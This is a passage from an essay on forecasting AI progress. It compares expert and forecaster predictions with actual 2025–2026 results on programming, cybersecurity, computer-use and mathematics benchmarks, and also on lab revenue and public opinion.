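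More recent forecasts concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 in which AI experts predicted the best score any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median prediction was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, reaching the 2030 figure about five years early.

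That set was small. A reader's comment on the institute's post says it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with only a 14% chance of solving each problem would get at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. If several such models take the test, the best score is more likely to be that high by luck. But the experts were forecasting the best score, so they should have allowed for this.

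The institute adds that experts and skilled general forecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks in earlier research, so this underestimate is less likely to be bad luck on one small problem set.

The 421 people covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did much better. They forecast the best benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The table shows the four benchmarks scored in percentages. The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model.

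| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts missed by 10 percentage points on average. Someone who expected no change would have missed by 30, so the median's skill score against that reference is about 0.67. This reference is easy to beat, because nearly everyone expected some improvement. Comparing the median forecasts with an extension of recent trends would better test whether the 421 people added anything.

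The median can also be much better than a typical forecast, because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. These forecasters were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they may have been more inclined than the institute's experts to predict rapid progress. But the two surveys used different benchmarks, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from who was surveyed.

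The same 421 forecasters did worse on results outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Benchmark scores have a clear recent trend and can't exceed 100%, while revenue and public opinion also depend on what millions of people decide.

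A result isn't always easier to predict than an action. Forecasters were right that scores would rise on all of these benchmarks, just as the historian might be right that the engineer will do something about the crack. They were much less reliable about how far scores would rise. To compare the two kinds of forecast fairly, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same system and problems. For each problem in a programming benchmark, people could estimate the chance that the model will solve it and predict which method it will try first. Researchers could then compare the accuracy of both forecasts with that of predictions based only on the model's past results.
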